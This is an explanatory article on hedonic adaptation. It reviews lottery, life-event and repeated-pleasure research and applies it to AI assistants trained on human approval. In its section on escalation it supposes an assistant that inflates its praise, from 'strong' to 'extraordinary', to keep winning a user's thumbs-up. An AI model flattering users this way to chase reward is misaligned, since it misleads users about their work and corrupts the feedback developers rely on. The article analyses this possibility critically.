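# Hedonic adaptation and the limits of rewarding AI systems for human reactions

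## What are hedonic adaptation and reaction-based reward?

Hedonic adaptation is the weakening of a good or bad feeling while its cause stays the same. A new car, for example, thrills its owner for a few weeks and then feels ordinary. Psychologists took the idea from the study of the senses and used it to ask whether anything can make people happier in the long term. It also matters for the many AI systems that learn from how people react to their outputs. If people react less and less to the same output, the reward for producing it may shrink, and training might then favour stronger or newer outputs.

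A joke shows the effect on a small scale, because it becomes less funny with repetition. In *Judgments of the Comic* (1911), the Columbia psychologist Harry Hollingworth had ten students sort 39 typed jokes into ten piles by funniness, with the best in pile one. They did this five times, a week apart. Hollingworth added up the jokes' average pile numbers, so a higher total meant a less funny set. The total rose from about 214 in the first week to 240 in the fifth, which was only about a tenth of the decline in funniness his method allowed for. He suspected that the real decline was larger. A joke already in the bottom pile could not move lower, and the students had to fill all ten piles every week, so a joke could stay in the same pile even if the whole set became less funny.

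People also expect compliments to lose their effect with repetition. In an experiment from *Kind words do not become tired words* (2020), participants predicted that someone who received several compliments over time would find each one less positive and less sincere than the last. But according to the paper's title and an Axios article, *Don't underestimate the power of compliments* (2023), compliments do not get tired. People may therefore be partly wrong about how others respond to repeated compliments.

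### Adaptation, the treadmill and the set point

Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic adaptation*, a chapter that later researchers still use as a reference point, define the phenomenon as "a reduction in the affective intensity of favorable and unfavorable circumstances". "Affective" here means felt. The circumstance can be lasting, such as a salary or a disability, or repeated, such as a joke heard many times. A narrower term, hedonic decline, refers to the fall in enjoyment over repeated exposure to the same stimulus. Researchers don't always separate the two terms. *Bored?*, a review of one laboratory's experiments, defines hedonic adaptation itself by repeated exposure.

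Feelings can also grow stronger with repetition, which psychologists call sensitization. Frederick and Loewenstein give the example of a disliked roommate who becomes more irritating each week. They also cite experiments in which people who were initially indifferent to pictures of faces, or to Pakistani folk music, came to like them more after repeated exposure.

Frederick and Loewenstein suggest that hedonic adaptation serves two functions. It protects the body, since prolonged fear or stress can contribute to ulcers and circulatory disease. It also keeps people alert to change. Someone whose eyes have adjusted to a dim auditorium can notice one bulb failing among hundreds, and Frederick and Loewenstein think feelings may work in a similar way. In their example, a prisoner in a seven-foot cell is at first so miserable that a nine-foot cell would seem hardly better. Once he has adapted,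 he is less unhappy and cares much more about the extra two feet.

The idea of a moving standard comes from the psychologist Harry Helson. According to Edwards (2018), in *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*, Helson began with a problem in colour vision, and his theory later spread to behavioural psychology and eventually economics. Its central idea is the adaptation level, a standard built from past experience against which a person feels or judges a new experience. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, explain it with weights. Someone who has mostly lifted light things finds a medium-weight box heavy, but finds the same box light after a week of lifting heavy ones. Every new experience shifts the standard a little, and psychologists have since written several formal models of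 how it moves.

In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied this to happiness in "Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society". According to Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022), in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, Brickman and Campbell assumed that people's responses to money and prestige follow the same rules as their responses to simple sensations. A pay rise pleases people because it exceeds what they are used to, and the pleasure fades as they get used to the new salary. Brickman and Campbell added that people compare an experience with other parts of their own lives and with what other people have, so a salary can disappoint because a colleague earns more.

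From this they concluded that if good things keep raising the standard, only a constant stream of new ones could keep anyone satisfied, and they compared that pursuit to a treadmill. They even inferred, as Luhmann and Intelisano report, that the happiest adult would be one with "a moderately unhappy childhood", because a low standard makes nearly everything an improvement. In a well-known line, people are condemned "to seek new levels of stimulation merely to maintain old levels of subjective pleasure". Stasiuk's *Hedonic Treadmill* credits the line and the term "treadmill" to Brickman's 1978 study of lottery winners and accident victims, whereas Klausen and colleagues trace the catchphrase to the 1971 paper.

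The hedonic treadmill is a much stronger claim than hedonic adaptation. Adaptation requires only that a feeling weaken, even if it weakens by a third and then stops. The treadmill claim is that gains bring no lasting rise in happiness because people return to a set point, their usual level of well-being. Brickman and Campbell put the set point at neutral, neither happy nor unhappy. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) argue instead, in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill*, that most people report more pleasant feeling than unpleasant, that set points differ from person to person, and that some people's set points move.

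Klausen and colleagues make a more basic criticism, which is that they think psychologists have modelled adaptation too closely on the senses. The word covers a range of processes, in their view, including no longer noticing a noise, lowering one's aspirations, and finding other things to care about. Their criticism fits one of Frederick and Loewenstein's own examples, in which a person loses the use of their legs and takes up Scrabble in place of tennis. Mobility now matters less to that person, but their feelings need not have dulled.

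### Feelings, judgements and drives

"Satisfaction" can mean two things that researchers measure separately. Momentary satisfaction is how good an experience feels at the time or just after it. Life satisfaction is a person's considered judgement of how their life is going, and it is harder to report. Frederick points out in *Hedonic Treadmill* (2007) that people have to recall and weigh up their whole life at once to judge it, rather than just say how they feel during some activity.

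Momentary pleasure and life satisfaction can move in opposite directions. Diener and colleagues compared people of different ages, using survey data from the Australian state of Victoria and from 42 countries. Satisfaction with work and home rose across the same ages at which pleasant emotions became less frequent. A finding about one is thus weak evidence about the other. A laugh, a click or a thumbs-up belongs with momentary pleasure, but much of the best-known research on the hedonic treadmill concerns how people judge their whole lives.

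Neuroscientists also distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a person can want something without liking it, as when someone keeps eating a bag of crisps after they have stopped enjoying it. A star rating given afterwards mostly reflects liking, while a return visit the next morning is closer to a measure of wanting, so a person's ratings could fall while their visits increase.

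### How a system learns from reactions

Reaction-based reward is a training or selection signal based on people's immediate responses to an output. A comedian uses this kind of signal when dropping jokes that got no laughs, as does a video service that promotes whatever people click on. For AI assistants, the main version is approval training, in which developers train the assistant on human ratings or choices, usually through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

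Reaction-based reward starts with a language model that can already write passable answers. Developers have it write two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the best one or scores each. That person may be a hired rater judging answers to other people's requests, or a user who clicks a thumbs-up during their own conversation.

People are slow and expensive, and training needs far more judgements than they can supply. So developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the judgements. It assigns every answer a number, *r*, and a common way to link those numbers to people's choices is

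$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When the two scores are equal, the formula gives each answer an even chance of being picked. If A scores one point higher, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 73 per cent, and if A scores three points higher, it is 95 per cent. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both does not change the prediction. Choices between two answers show which one people preferred, but not whether they were delighted with both or tired of both.

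In the last stage, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them in place of people, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for differing too much from the original model, because an assistant trained hard for high scores can learn to produce odd text that the reward model overrates. The reward model's scoring rule doesn't change until someone retrains it on new judgements. Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the recorded choices.

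### When the reaction is part of the quality

How much a fading reaction matters depends on what the reaction is used for. A rater's approval of a mathematical proof is evidence, sometimes poor evidence, that the proof is correct, but the rater's feelings don't affect whether it is valid. A reader who is bored by the tenth reading has learned nothing new about its validity. Developers can also have a program check the steps instead of relying on a rater.

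A joke has no such independent check, and it is hard to say what would make it good if it never amused anyone. Amusement also depends heavily on the listener. In five preregistered studies, the largest with 54,905 participants, *The Relative Importance of Joke and Audience Characteristics in Eliciting Amusement* attributes more of the variation in funniness ratings to differences between people than to differences between jokes. Words of consolation have mostly failed if a grieving person feels just as alone after hearing them, but comforting words can also be false, so comfort is not the only measure of them. Many requests to assistants fall between tasks that can be checked independently and those that depend on a person's reaction. Advice on a business plan, for example, can be sound or unsound, and it can also be encouraging.

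Philosophers disagree about what it means when a good joke stops getting a laugh. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, quoted in the essay *That Joke Isnt Funny Anymore*, hold that the joke is as funny as ever and that repetition only interferes with the response. People still tell a worn-out joke to friends who haven't heard it, whereas they wouldn't serve friends cake that had gone stale. The essay argues that a joke's context, including earlier tellings, is part of the joke, so the tenth telling is a different joke from the first. Repetition can even help a joke, as when the stand-up Stewart Lee gets five good minutes out of repeating one weak pun about sardines. The disagreement affects how to interpret the ratings given to a system that learns from laughs. If D'Arms and Jacobson are right, a low rating at the tenth telling is a kind of measurement error, but on the essay's view it may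 be accurate for that listener on that day.

### The argument for escalation

Put adaptation together with reaction-based reward and a simple argument suggests itself. It has four premises:

1. People's reactions to the same output fade.
2. The faded reactions reach the system as reward.
3. Stronger or newer outputs restore the reaction.
4. The system can produce such outputs, and nothing stops it.

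The conclusion is that the system escalates: the intensity of its outputs rises over time, driven by the attempt to keep reactions up.

A novelist might be pleased when an AI assistant calls her chapter "strong", and click the thumbs-up. By the twentieth chapter, the assistant always says "strong" and she no longer clicks. When it calls a chapter "extraordinary", she clicks again. If those clicks are used in training, the assistant becomes more likely to say "extraordinary" to her, and perhaps to everyone else, until that word stops getting clicks too.

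Each step in the argument could fail on its own, so each needs its own evidence. Premise 1 is about people. Studies of whether people return to their old level of happiness after a large gain test it over a whole life, and studies of how small repeated pleasures fade test it closer to the scale of a single answer. The argument also needs premise 1 to hold for people who use AI assistants every day, which requires separate evidence. People might adapt in what they feel, what they expect or how they use a rating scale. The difference matters for both premise 1 and premise 2, because ratings and pleasure can change independently.

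Premise 2 also depends on whose judgements developers collect, and when. It is therefore the premise to examine when working out what adaptation predicts for assistants trained on approval, and better ways of collecting feedback would be aimed at making it false. Premise 3 depends on what revives a faded pleasure, and on when a fading reaction favours a stronger output over one that is merely different. An assistant could satisfy the premise as worded by varying its praise to keep its user happy, without making the praise more intense. As for premise 4, training also rewards things other than reactions, and developers can intervene. The most direct test of premise 4 and of the conclusion is whether people and systems that have depended on reactions for years have escalated.

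## Do people return to their old happiness after a large gain?

The best-known evidence for the hedonic treadmill is a 1978 paper by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, "Lottery Winners and Accident Victims: Is Happiness Relative?", which compared 22 lottery winners with 22 people who had not won. Researchers have since followed far larger groups for much longer. These studies suggest that people often adapt to a gain, but not always fully, and that how much they seem to adapt depends on whether researchers ask about mood or about life as a whole.

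### The lottery winners of 1978

Brickman's team interviewed 22 people who had won large prizes in the Illinois State Lottery. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, put the average prize at $1.18 million in 2011 dollars and the smallest at $123,000. The study also included 22 controls, whom the team found through phone books for the winners' areas, and 29 people whom accidents had left paraplegic or quadriplegic. Everyone rated their present happiness on a scale from 0 to 5, and used the same scale to rate their enjoyment of everyday pleasures such as hearing a funny joke or getting a compliment.

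| Group | People | Present happiness | Everyday pleasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 22 | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| Controls | 22 | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 29 | 2.96 | 3.48 |

The winners were slightly happier than the controls, but chance could easily explain the difference. They also enjoyed everyday pleasures less, and that difference was statistically significant. Adaptation-level theory predicts both results. The thrill of winning raises the standard by which people judge other pleasures, so breakfast or a magazine seems duller, and the new pleasures the money buys become ordinary over time.

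However, adaptation is a change over time, and the team interviewed each person only once. The winners' happiness might have risen and fallen back, but it might also never have risen, or they might have started out less happy than the controls. The interviewers asked people how happy they used to be, but memory is much less reliable than an earlier measurement. The accident victims rated their past happiness at 4.41, against 3.32 for the controls, and Brickman's team concluded that the victims were idealising their old lives.

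The study was also very small, with 22 people in each group. The winners' average happiness was about 0.17 standard deviations above the controls', where a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. With so few people, the margin of error is nearly 0.6 in either direction, so the data fit anything from a moderate loss of happiness to a gain of about 0.7. The comparison is good evidence against the idea that a million dollars makes most people ecstatic for good, but it can't show whether the prize does nothing or helps a great deal.

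Popular accounts usually leave this out. The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident* cites the 1978 study as evidence that a lottery win can't buy happiness. It also describes all the injured people as car accident victims, although the original title refers only to accidents. A more serious error, and a common one, is the claim that the winners and the paralysed were equally happy, when their averages were more than a point apart on a five-point range. Diener and colleagues calculated that the injured were about 0.75 standard deviations below the controls, a gap that most psychologists would call large. Later reviews, many of them in rehabilitation journals that happiness researchers rarely cite, found similar gaps.

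The injured people's average rating was still above the middle of the scale, but Diener and colleagues reject the common inference that they had adapted. Most people rate themselves above the middle, so a person can do so and still be much less happy than before. A rating higher than outsiders would have guessed mainly shows that their guesses were inaccurate.

### Swedish winners, up to 22 years later

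Unlike the 1978 team, Lindqvist and colleagues had a large group of people among whom luck alone had decided who got how much. They used records from two Swedish lotteries, Kombi and Triss. Kombi is a subscription lottery that raises money for the Social Democratic Party. For each big Kombi winner, Sweden's statistics agency picked four players of the same sex and birth year who held the same number of tickets that month and did not win a large prize. Triss sells scratch cards, and some winners go on a daily television show, where another draw sets their prize. Some win a lump sum of between $7,000 and $700,000, and others a monthly income for 10 to 50 years. The researchers had no records of Triss players who won nothing, so they compared people who had won more with people who had won less under the same rules.

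In 2016, between 5 and 22 years after the draws, the agency posted a questionnaire to these players. The covering letter didn't mention lotteries, so that winners wouldn't answer with their luck in mind. The researchers received 3,362 responses, a rate of 69 per cent, from people who had won $277 million between them after tax. They found no sign that winning more made a person more or less likely to reply. They had also published their plan of analysis before they saw any answers, which stopped them from trying many analyses and reporting only the most striking. Their estimates come from the equation

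$$y_{is} = \alpha L_{i,0} + Z_{i,-1}\gamma + X_i\beta + \varepsilon_i$$

in which *y* is the well-being of person *i*, measured *s* years after the draw, and *L* is the prize in units of $100,000. *Z* stands for the person's characteristics in the year before the draw, such as income and marital status. *X* identifies the group of players within which the prize was random, and *ε* covers everything else that affects the answer. The number of interest is *α*, the difference that each $100,000 makes.

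| Measure | Effect of $100,000, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Effect in points on the original scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | 0.043 to 0.091 | 0.09 (scale of 1 to 6) |
| Life satisfaction | 0.037 | 0.010 to 0.064 | 0.07 (scale of 0 to 10) |
| Happiness | 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.043 | 0.03 (scale of 0 to 10) |
| Mental health | 0.013 | −0.018 to 0.044 | 0.07 (scale of 12 to 48) |

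These effects are small. If they grow in proportion to the prize, $500,000 raises life satisfaction by about a third of a point out of ten. Lindqvist and colleagues use German survey data on commuting to estimate that $100,000 improves well-being about as much as cutting a person's daily commute by 25 to 40 minutes.

But the gain in life satisfaction lasted. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, the estimate was 0.058 standard deviations per $100,000, higher than for the whole sample. The estimates for happiness and mental health didn't shrink with time either. Only the effect on satisfaction with finances declined. Lindqvist and colleagues caution that the year in which people won was not random, so the early winners may have differed from the later ones in relevant ways.

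The study also can't show how life satisfaction changed in the first five years after a win, because nobody answered the questionnaire that early. It might have jumped after the win, fallen by half of that gain within two years and then stayed level. The results rule out complete adaptation, but they are compatible with a good deal of early adaptation.

The results from Lindqvist and colleagues also fit the 1978 study better than its reputation suggests. When the team converted Brickman's result to the same units, it came to 0.014 standard deviations of happiness per $100,000, almost the same as their own 0.016. The conversion assumes that the tenth $100,000 helps as much as the first, which is doubtful for prizes as large as those in Illinois. Still, both studies may have observed much the same small effect, which Brickman's sample was too small to distinguish from zero.

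The studies published in between reached very different results, and small samples were again part of the problem. Jonathan Gardner and Andrew Oswald reported in 2007 that British winners had better mental health two years after a win, but they had only 137 winners, with an average prize of $8,800. Scaled up to $100,000, their estimate is nearly three standard deviations, which is too large to be a credible effect of money. Mikael Lindahl's 2005 Swedish study had 626 winners and smaller errors, but Lindqvist and colleagues calculate that it had only a 6.5 per cent chance of detecting the largest effect on mental health consistent with their own data. When a study with so little chance of detecting an effect finds a statistically significant one, it overstates the effect almost sevenfold on average.

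### Why life satisfaction rose more than mood

The four Swedish measures differ in how much they rely on people's judgments and how much on their feelings. For the life satisfaction question, people assess their lives, "taking all things together". The mental health questionnaire has twelve items on how often people have had certain good and bad feelings in the past two weeks. The happiness question falls between the two, since it is about a feeling but begins with "All things considered". People's answers on happiness and life satisfaction were highly correlated (0.86), but the money had a clearly larger effect on life satisfaction than on happiness.

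Lindqvist and colleagues think most of the explanation is financial. When they adjusted for satisfaction with finances, the effect of a prize on life satisfaction fell by 73 per cent. They found no comparable improvement in people's satisfaction with their health, friends, relatives, home or neighbourhood. They did find a hint that winners were happier with their spare time, which would make sense because winners work slightly less. This part of the analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because it was not in the published plan and satisfaction with finances was not randomly assigned.

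It is plausible, though, because the winners still had much of the money. Earlier work on the same lottery records showed that they spent it slowly, often put it into low-risk bonds, and were detectably richer more than a decade later. A person judging their whole life will count financial security in its favour, even if they haven't thought about it for weeks. Their mood on a given day depends more on how they slept and who they talked to, and savings don't change either very much.

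The Swedish data can't show whether winners' mood adapted while their judgement of their lives did not, because they include no measurement from soon after the win. Mood may have risen and then faded, or it may hardly have risen at all. Comparisons between rich and poor suggest that money may never have had much effect on mood. A prize of $100,000, spread over 20 years, is worth about $6,000 a year. Life satisfaction rose by about as much as one would predict from comparing Swedes whose incomes differ by that amount, but happiness and mental health rose by only a third of the predicted amount. Much of the association between income and good mood therefore probably has some other cause, such as poor health that lowers both.

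### Gains in the first months and years

Experiments with poorer households cover the period that the Swedish survey missed. In *The Half-Life of Happiness*, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018) studied a charity's programme that gave simple new houses to families in Latin American slums. The families were chosen at random, so those not chosen could serve as controls. The new houses raised the families' reported well-being substantially, but about 60 per cent of the gain was gone after eight months on average. A house is a fairly good test of hedonic adaptation because the family still has it after the pleasure fades.

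The evidence on cash grants is harder to interpret. Lindqvist and colleagues note that unconditional grants raised well-being in the short run in Kenya and Malawi but not in Ecuador. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer American trial in which 1,000 adults on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Stress fell a good deal at first, but the researchers found no benefit to mental health after the first year, even though the payments continued.

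Some of that may be adaptation to a steady income. But the recipients' food security, meaning reliable access to enough food, also improved only briefly, so their circumstances may have worsened again along with their feelings. Hedonic adaptation in the strict sense requires the cause of the feeling to stay the same, but a fixed monthly payment can bring less relief over time, for example if the recipient takes on higher rent.

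The housing and lottery results are compatible if people lose part of the added happiness early and keep the rest. The results may also differ because a house for a family in a slum is a different kind of gain from a lottery prize for a Swede on an average income. No study cited here follows the same people from the week of a large gain through the next twenty years.

### Five revisions to the treadmill

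By the time of the Swedish survey, psychologists had abandoned the simplest version of the treadmill model. Diener and colleagues had proposed five changes to the model that Brickman and Campbell set out in 1971, drawing mainly on annual surveys of the same people.

Their first change to the model is that people return to a positive baseline, not the neutral one that Brickman and Campbell proposed. In about three quarters of the samples that Diener and a co-author reviewed, people reported more pleasant than unpleasant feeling. This was also true of groups with very different ways of life, including the Amish, the Maasai and the Inughuit of Greenland. In the World Values Survey, 80 per cent of respondents called themselves very or quite happy. The finding is compatible with the rest of the model, since people could return to a positive baseline as reliably as to a neutral one.

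People also have different baselines. Identical twins who grew up apart are much more alike in well-being than fraternal twins who grew up apart, which suggests that well-being is partly inherited. Personality also predicts well-being better than age, income or any other single demographic factor, and few of those factors correlate with well-being above 0.2. This second revision makes small cross-sectional studies even harder to interpret, because two groups of 22 can easily differ by chance if people differ widely in happiness before anything happens to them.

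The third revision is that one person may have several set points. As the first section described, satisfaction with work and home rises at the ages when pleasant emotions become less frequent. Diener and colleagues found that different parts of well-being also change somewhat independently within individuals. Over eight years in the Australian state of Victoria, changes in people's satisfaction with their work correlated at 0.48 with changes in their satisfaction with their marriage, so either one accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Unpleasant feelings were also more stable over the long term than pleasant ones, so if people do return to a baseline, it may be more a baseline of distress than of joy.

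Diener and colleagues' fourth revision to the treadmill theory is that long-term levels of happiness can change. They call this perhaps the most important revision because it directly contradicts the theory. In a 17-year German survey, 24 per cent of people's life satisfaction differed significantly between the first five years and the last five. About 9 per cent of people moved by roughly two standard deviations or more, enough to take someone from the middle of the population to near one end. Stability is still the norm, since the other three quarters showed no significant change.

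They also point out that wealth and human rights predict a nation's average well-being, even though its citizens have had decades to get used to both. This is weaker evidence, since countries differ in many other ways and people in different places may use the rating scale differently.

The fifth revision is that people differ in how far they adapt to the same event. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, followed more than 24,000 people for 15 years, some of whom married or lost a spouse. On average, these people reacted to the event and then moved back towards their baseline. But those who reacted most positively to marriage tended to be above their old level many years later, while others ended up below it. Diener and colleagues report that changes in happiness after marriage varied almost as much between people as their initial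 baselines did.

People who were less satisfied before marriage gained the most from it in the long run. The researchers had expected the happiest people to react most strongly. Diener and colleagues suggest that very satisfied people often already have plenty of friends and support, so a spouse adds less. This variation in long-term gains counts against the idea that adaptation works like the regulation of body temperature, which brings nearly everyone back to the same level.

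### Which events people adapt to

Marriage is the clearest case of the average person adapting to a happy event. In German and British surveys, life satisfaction peaked around the wedding and returned to its earlier level within a couple of years, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*. Recovery from widowhood takes much longer, about eight years according to Diener and colleagues, and even then it wasn't quite complete.

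Life satisfaction hardly recovers after some losses. In two national surveys that followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, life satisfaction dropped and mostly stayed down. Among people certified as 100 per cent disabled, it was 1.20 standard deviations below its earlier level. People who lose their jobs can also remain less satisfied after they find new ones. Diener and colleagues admit that none of the current theories explains why.

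Researchers using the same survey can disagree about the same events. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), Clark, Diener and colleagues analysed German data and could not reject complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or being laid off. They found little evidence that men adapt to unemployment. Yet Diener and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, had listed divorce and layoffs among the events with lasting effects. Part of the disagreement is statistical, because data that cannot rule out a full return to earlier happiness may not rule out an 80 per cent return either.

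The choice of baseline also affects the answer. Life satisfaction often begins to change before an event, as when a couple get engaged or a marriage starts to break down. A researcher who uses the year before a divorce as the baseline compares later life with a period that was already bad, and will find a more complete recovery than one who goes back five years.

*Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of longitudinal results from 188 publications and 65,911 people. It covers four family events (marriage, divorce, bereavement and childbirth) and four work events, including losing a job and finding another. For most events, the effects on people's judgements of their lives were stronger and more consistent than the effects on their feelings. This agrees with the Swedish lottery study, which used a different method. Buecker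 (2023) also cites the meta-analysis for the view that the effects on judgements last longer.

Luhmann and colleagues also found that the effects of an event didn't depend on whether people generally consider it desirable. Researchers can therefore predict little about how an event will change well-being, or for how long, from knowing that it is welcome. This differs from a simple treadmill, in which well-being would rise briefly after every good event and fall briefly after every bad one.

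### What survives of the treadmill

Some gains bring a lasting rise in happiness. Luhmann and Intelisano write that after a shift in the field during the 2000s, most researchers accepted that well-being is usually stable but can change permanently. Diener and colleagues still answer "a resounding 'yes'" to the question of whether adaptation is an important idea. Adaptation helps explain why circumstances that people care about a great deal, such as income and health, are only weakly related to how happy they say they are.

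Adaptation is common but often partial, and its extent depends on the event, the person and the measure, so an automatic process like the eye's adjustment to the dark probably doesn't explain all of it. Diener and colleagues discuss attention as an alternative explanation. Daniel Kahneman and Richard Thaler proposed that a circumstance affects well-being for as long as it keeps drawing attention, and that some circumstances lose their novelty sooner than others. By their account, people soon stop noticing a new kitchen but keep noticing chronic pain. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert added that events people can't explain to themselves hold their attention longer. When Diener and colleagues wrote in 2006, nobody had tested either idea rigorously.

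These studies only partly support premise 1 of the escalation argument. Feelings about a gain often fade, sometimes within months, but a benefit can last for more than a decade, and people can remain more satisfied with their lives even when their mood has hardly changed. A lottery prize is also a single event, whereas an assistant's user may get the same kind of praise several times in an afternoon.

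## How do repeated pleasures fade, and what restores them?

Experiments on small repeated pleasures resemble everyday use of an AI assistant more closely than studies of lottery winners do, because the exposures are short, frequent and similar, and people usually rate them within minutes. Psychologists have run these experiments with songs, snacks, photographs, films and massages. The comparison is imperfect because an assistant's answers, unlike a replayed song, differ in content even when the tone is the same, and people may not respond to a chatbot as they do to a song.

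### The standard experiment

In the standard experiment, people repeat one pleasant experience and rate how much they enjoy it each time. In 1999 Rebecca Ratner, Barbara Kahn and Daniel Kahneman played people a 45-second sample of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession. The listeners enjoyed it at first, but decidedly less after the sixth play, according to Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011), in *Is variety the spice of life?*

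In their review *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline*, Galak and Redden (2018) describe declining enjoyment as the typical result of repeating a pleasure. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes three patterns among individuals: some people's enjoyment stays flat, some people's falls steadily, and other people's drops quickly near the start. A group's average enjoyment can therefore decline gradually even though some members tire almost at once and others don't tire at all.

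### Why enjoyment falls

Galak and Redden group the causes of hedonic decline into physiological feedback, perceptual changes and self-reflection. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, had already proposed much the same scheme. He illustrates the first two causes with a glass of lemonade on a hot day. The first sips quench the drinker's thirst, which takes away some of the pleasure. Meanwhile her sense of taste adjusts, so the lemonade seems less sweet, and her attention moves to the sounds and people in the room. The third cause, self-reflection, depends on memory. People enjoy something less if they feel they have had it over and over.

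Bodily feedback explains less of why pleasures fade than people tend to think. Liking for a food can drop within a couple of minutes, which is too fast for digestion to be the cause, and the size of the drop depends little on the food's calories or nutrients. A new food can also restore salivation in someone who has just eaten a large meal. The pleasure of songs and photographs fades too, without any digestion, so the pleasure of praise could fade in the same way.

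The evidence for self-reflection comes from experiments that change how repetitive an experience seems without changing the experience itself. In one of the three studies in *Reducing Satiation* (Redden, 2008), people ate jelly beans that had either specific labels, such as "cherry" and "orange", or the general label "jelly bean". Their enjoyment declined more slowly with the specific labels, although everyone ate the same assortment. Redden argues that specific labels draw attention to the differences between the beans, which makes eating them seem less repetitive. In a later experiment by Redden and Jeff Galak, people looked at one beach photo for five minutes and then marked on a scale how much they had viewed it. Those given a scale that made the amount seem high enjoyed the photo less the next time.

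People can even tire of a food by thinking about eating it. Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2010 that people who imagined eating a cheese cube 30 times were more satiated on cheese than people who imagined moving one. Redden also notes that people who counted their swallows during a meal lost enjoyment faster, and that people with amnesia show less satiation. The standard experiment may therefore exaggerate the decline, because rating a song after every play reminds people how often they have heard it. Similarly, users who receive the same compliments from an assistant might tire of them at different speeds, depending on whether they notice the pattern.

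### What habituation predicts

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Richard Thompson and William Spencer set out its main features in 1966. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) applies a list of ten such features to rewards. Several of these features suggest ways to restore a faded response.

After a break from a stimulus, the response to it returns at least partly, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. The decline also applies mostly to the repeated stimulus, a property called stimulus specificity, so someone who is tired of one song can still enjoy a different one. In dishabituation, a different stimulus revives the response to the original, as when an old song sounds better after an unfamiliar one. This effect weakens each time the same interrupting stimulus is repeated.

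None of these effects requires a stronger stimulus. Responses to weak stimuli do decline faster than responses to intense ones, and a very intense stimulus may produce no measurable decline. But this compares stimuli that are weak or intense from the start, so it doesn't establish that strengthening a faded stimulus will revive the response. A louder or sweeter version might work simply because it is different. Adaptation-level theory gives a more direct reason to expect a stronger stimulus to revive the response, but only briefly, because each increase also raises the person's standard for judging later stimuli.

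Lloyd and colleagues based their account partly on experiments in which animals worked to switch on a light. The animals worked less as a session went on, even though a light can't fill them up as food does. They also responded less when the light came more often, whereas more frequent food or water brings more responses. Lloyd and colleagues count smiles and praise among the rewards that fade quickly, like the light.

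One review found that praise improved people's performance on a task less if the experimenter had already praised them. However, the studies in that review can't distinguish habituation from a satisfied need for approval. They also measure what people will do for praise, which is closer to wanting than to liking.

### Pauses

Even a one-minute pause between plays can keep a favourite song enjoyable. In the first experiment by Galak and colleagues, 106 people chose their three favourites from a list of 21 songs. Some then heard their top choice nine times, while others heard a mixture of all three. Within each group, people had either a one-minute pause between songs or no pause. Enjoyment of the single song fell substantially without pauses, but the researchers could not detect a reliable fall with them.

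As a result, listeners who had no pauses enjoyed the mixture more than their favourite alone, while those who had pauses enjoyed the favourite more. On average across both playlists, however, listeners enjoyed the session somewhat more without pauses.

Longer intervals have produced conflicting results. People who ate the same macaroni cheese once a week for five weeks showed no sign of tiring of it. But in *Variety Amnesia* (Galak, Redden and Kruger, 2009), people who heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times had hardly recovered their enjoyment of it three weeks later. They enjoyed it as much as ever only if the researchers first asked them to recall other musicians they had heard in the meantime.

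A pause may be better at preventing a decline in liking than at reversing one. The week-long pauses between macaroni meals began before anyone was sick of the food, while the three-week pause in listening came after 20 choruses. However, *Lack of Autonomy and Spontaneous Recovery from Hedonic Decline* (Si, Hu and Dai, 2025) describes a return to the earlier level of liking as typical.

### Interruptions

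Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis reported in 2008 that people enjoyed a three-minute massage more, and would pay more to repeat it, if it stopped for 20 seconds in the middle. Yet people asked to choose beforehand preferred no breaks. Nelson and Meyvis then worked with Jeff Galak to test an interruption that hardly anyone wants, the commercial break. *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions* (Nelson, Meyvis and Galak, 2009) describes six studies in which some people watched a programme straight through and others watched it with interruptions. The table gives average ratings from five of the studies, where higher numbers mean more enjoyment.

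| Programme | Scale | Uninterrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, with or without adverts | −5 to 5, compared with another sitcom | −0.90 | 0.92 |
| Animated sword fight, with or without an advert | 1 to 7, compared with another clip | 4.47 | 5.38 |
| Duck documentary, adverts around it or within it | 1 to 9 | 3.54 | 4.13 |
| Two nature films, in sequence or alternating | 1 to 9 | 4.62 | 5.20 |
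| Dance video that people tire of, adverts around it or within it | 1 to 9 | 3.41 | 5.35 |
| Dance video that people don't tire of, adverts around it or within it | 1 to 9 | 5.38 | 5.15 |

Dull adverts could make any programme look good by comparison, so the researchers interrupted the sword fight with an advert that people liked at least as much as the cartoon. For the ducks and the dance videos, everyone saw the same adverts, and only their position differed. The nature films had no adverts, and the second half of each film instead followed the first half of the other.

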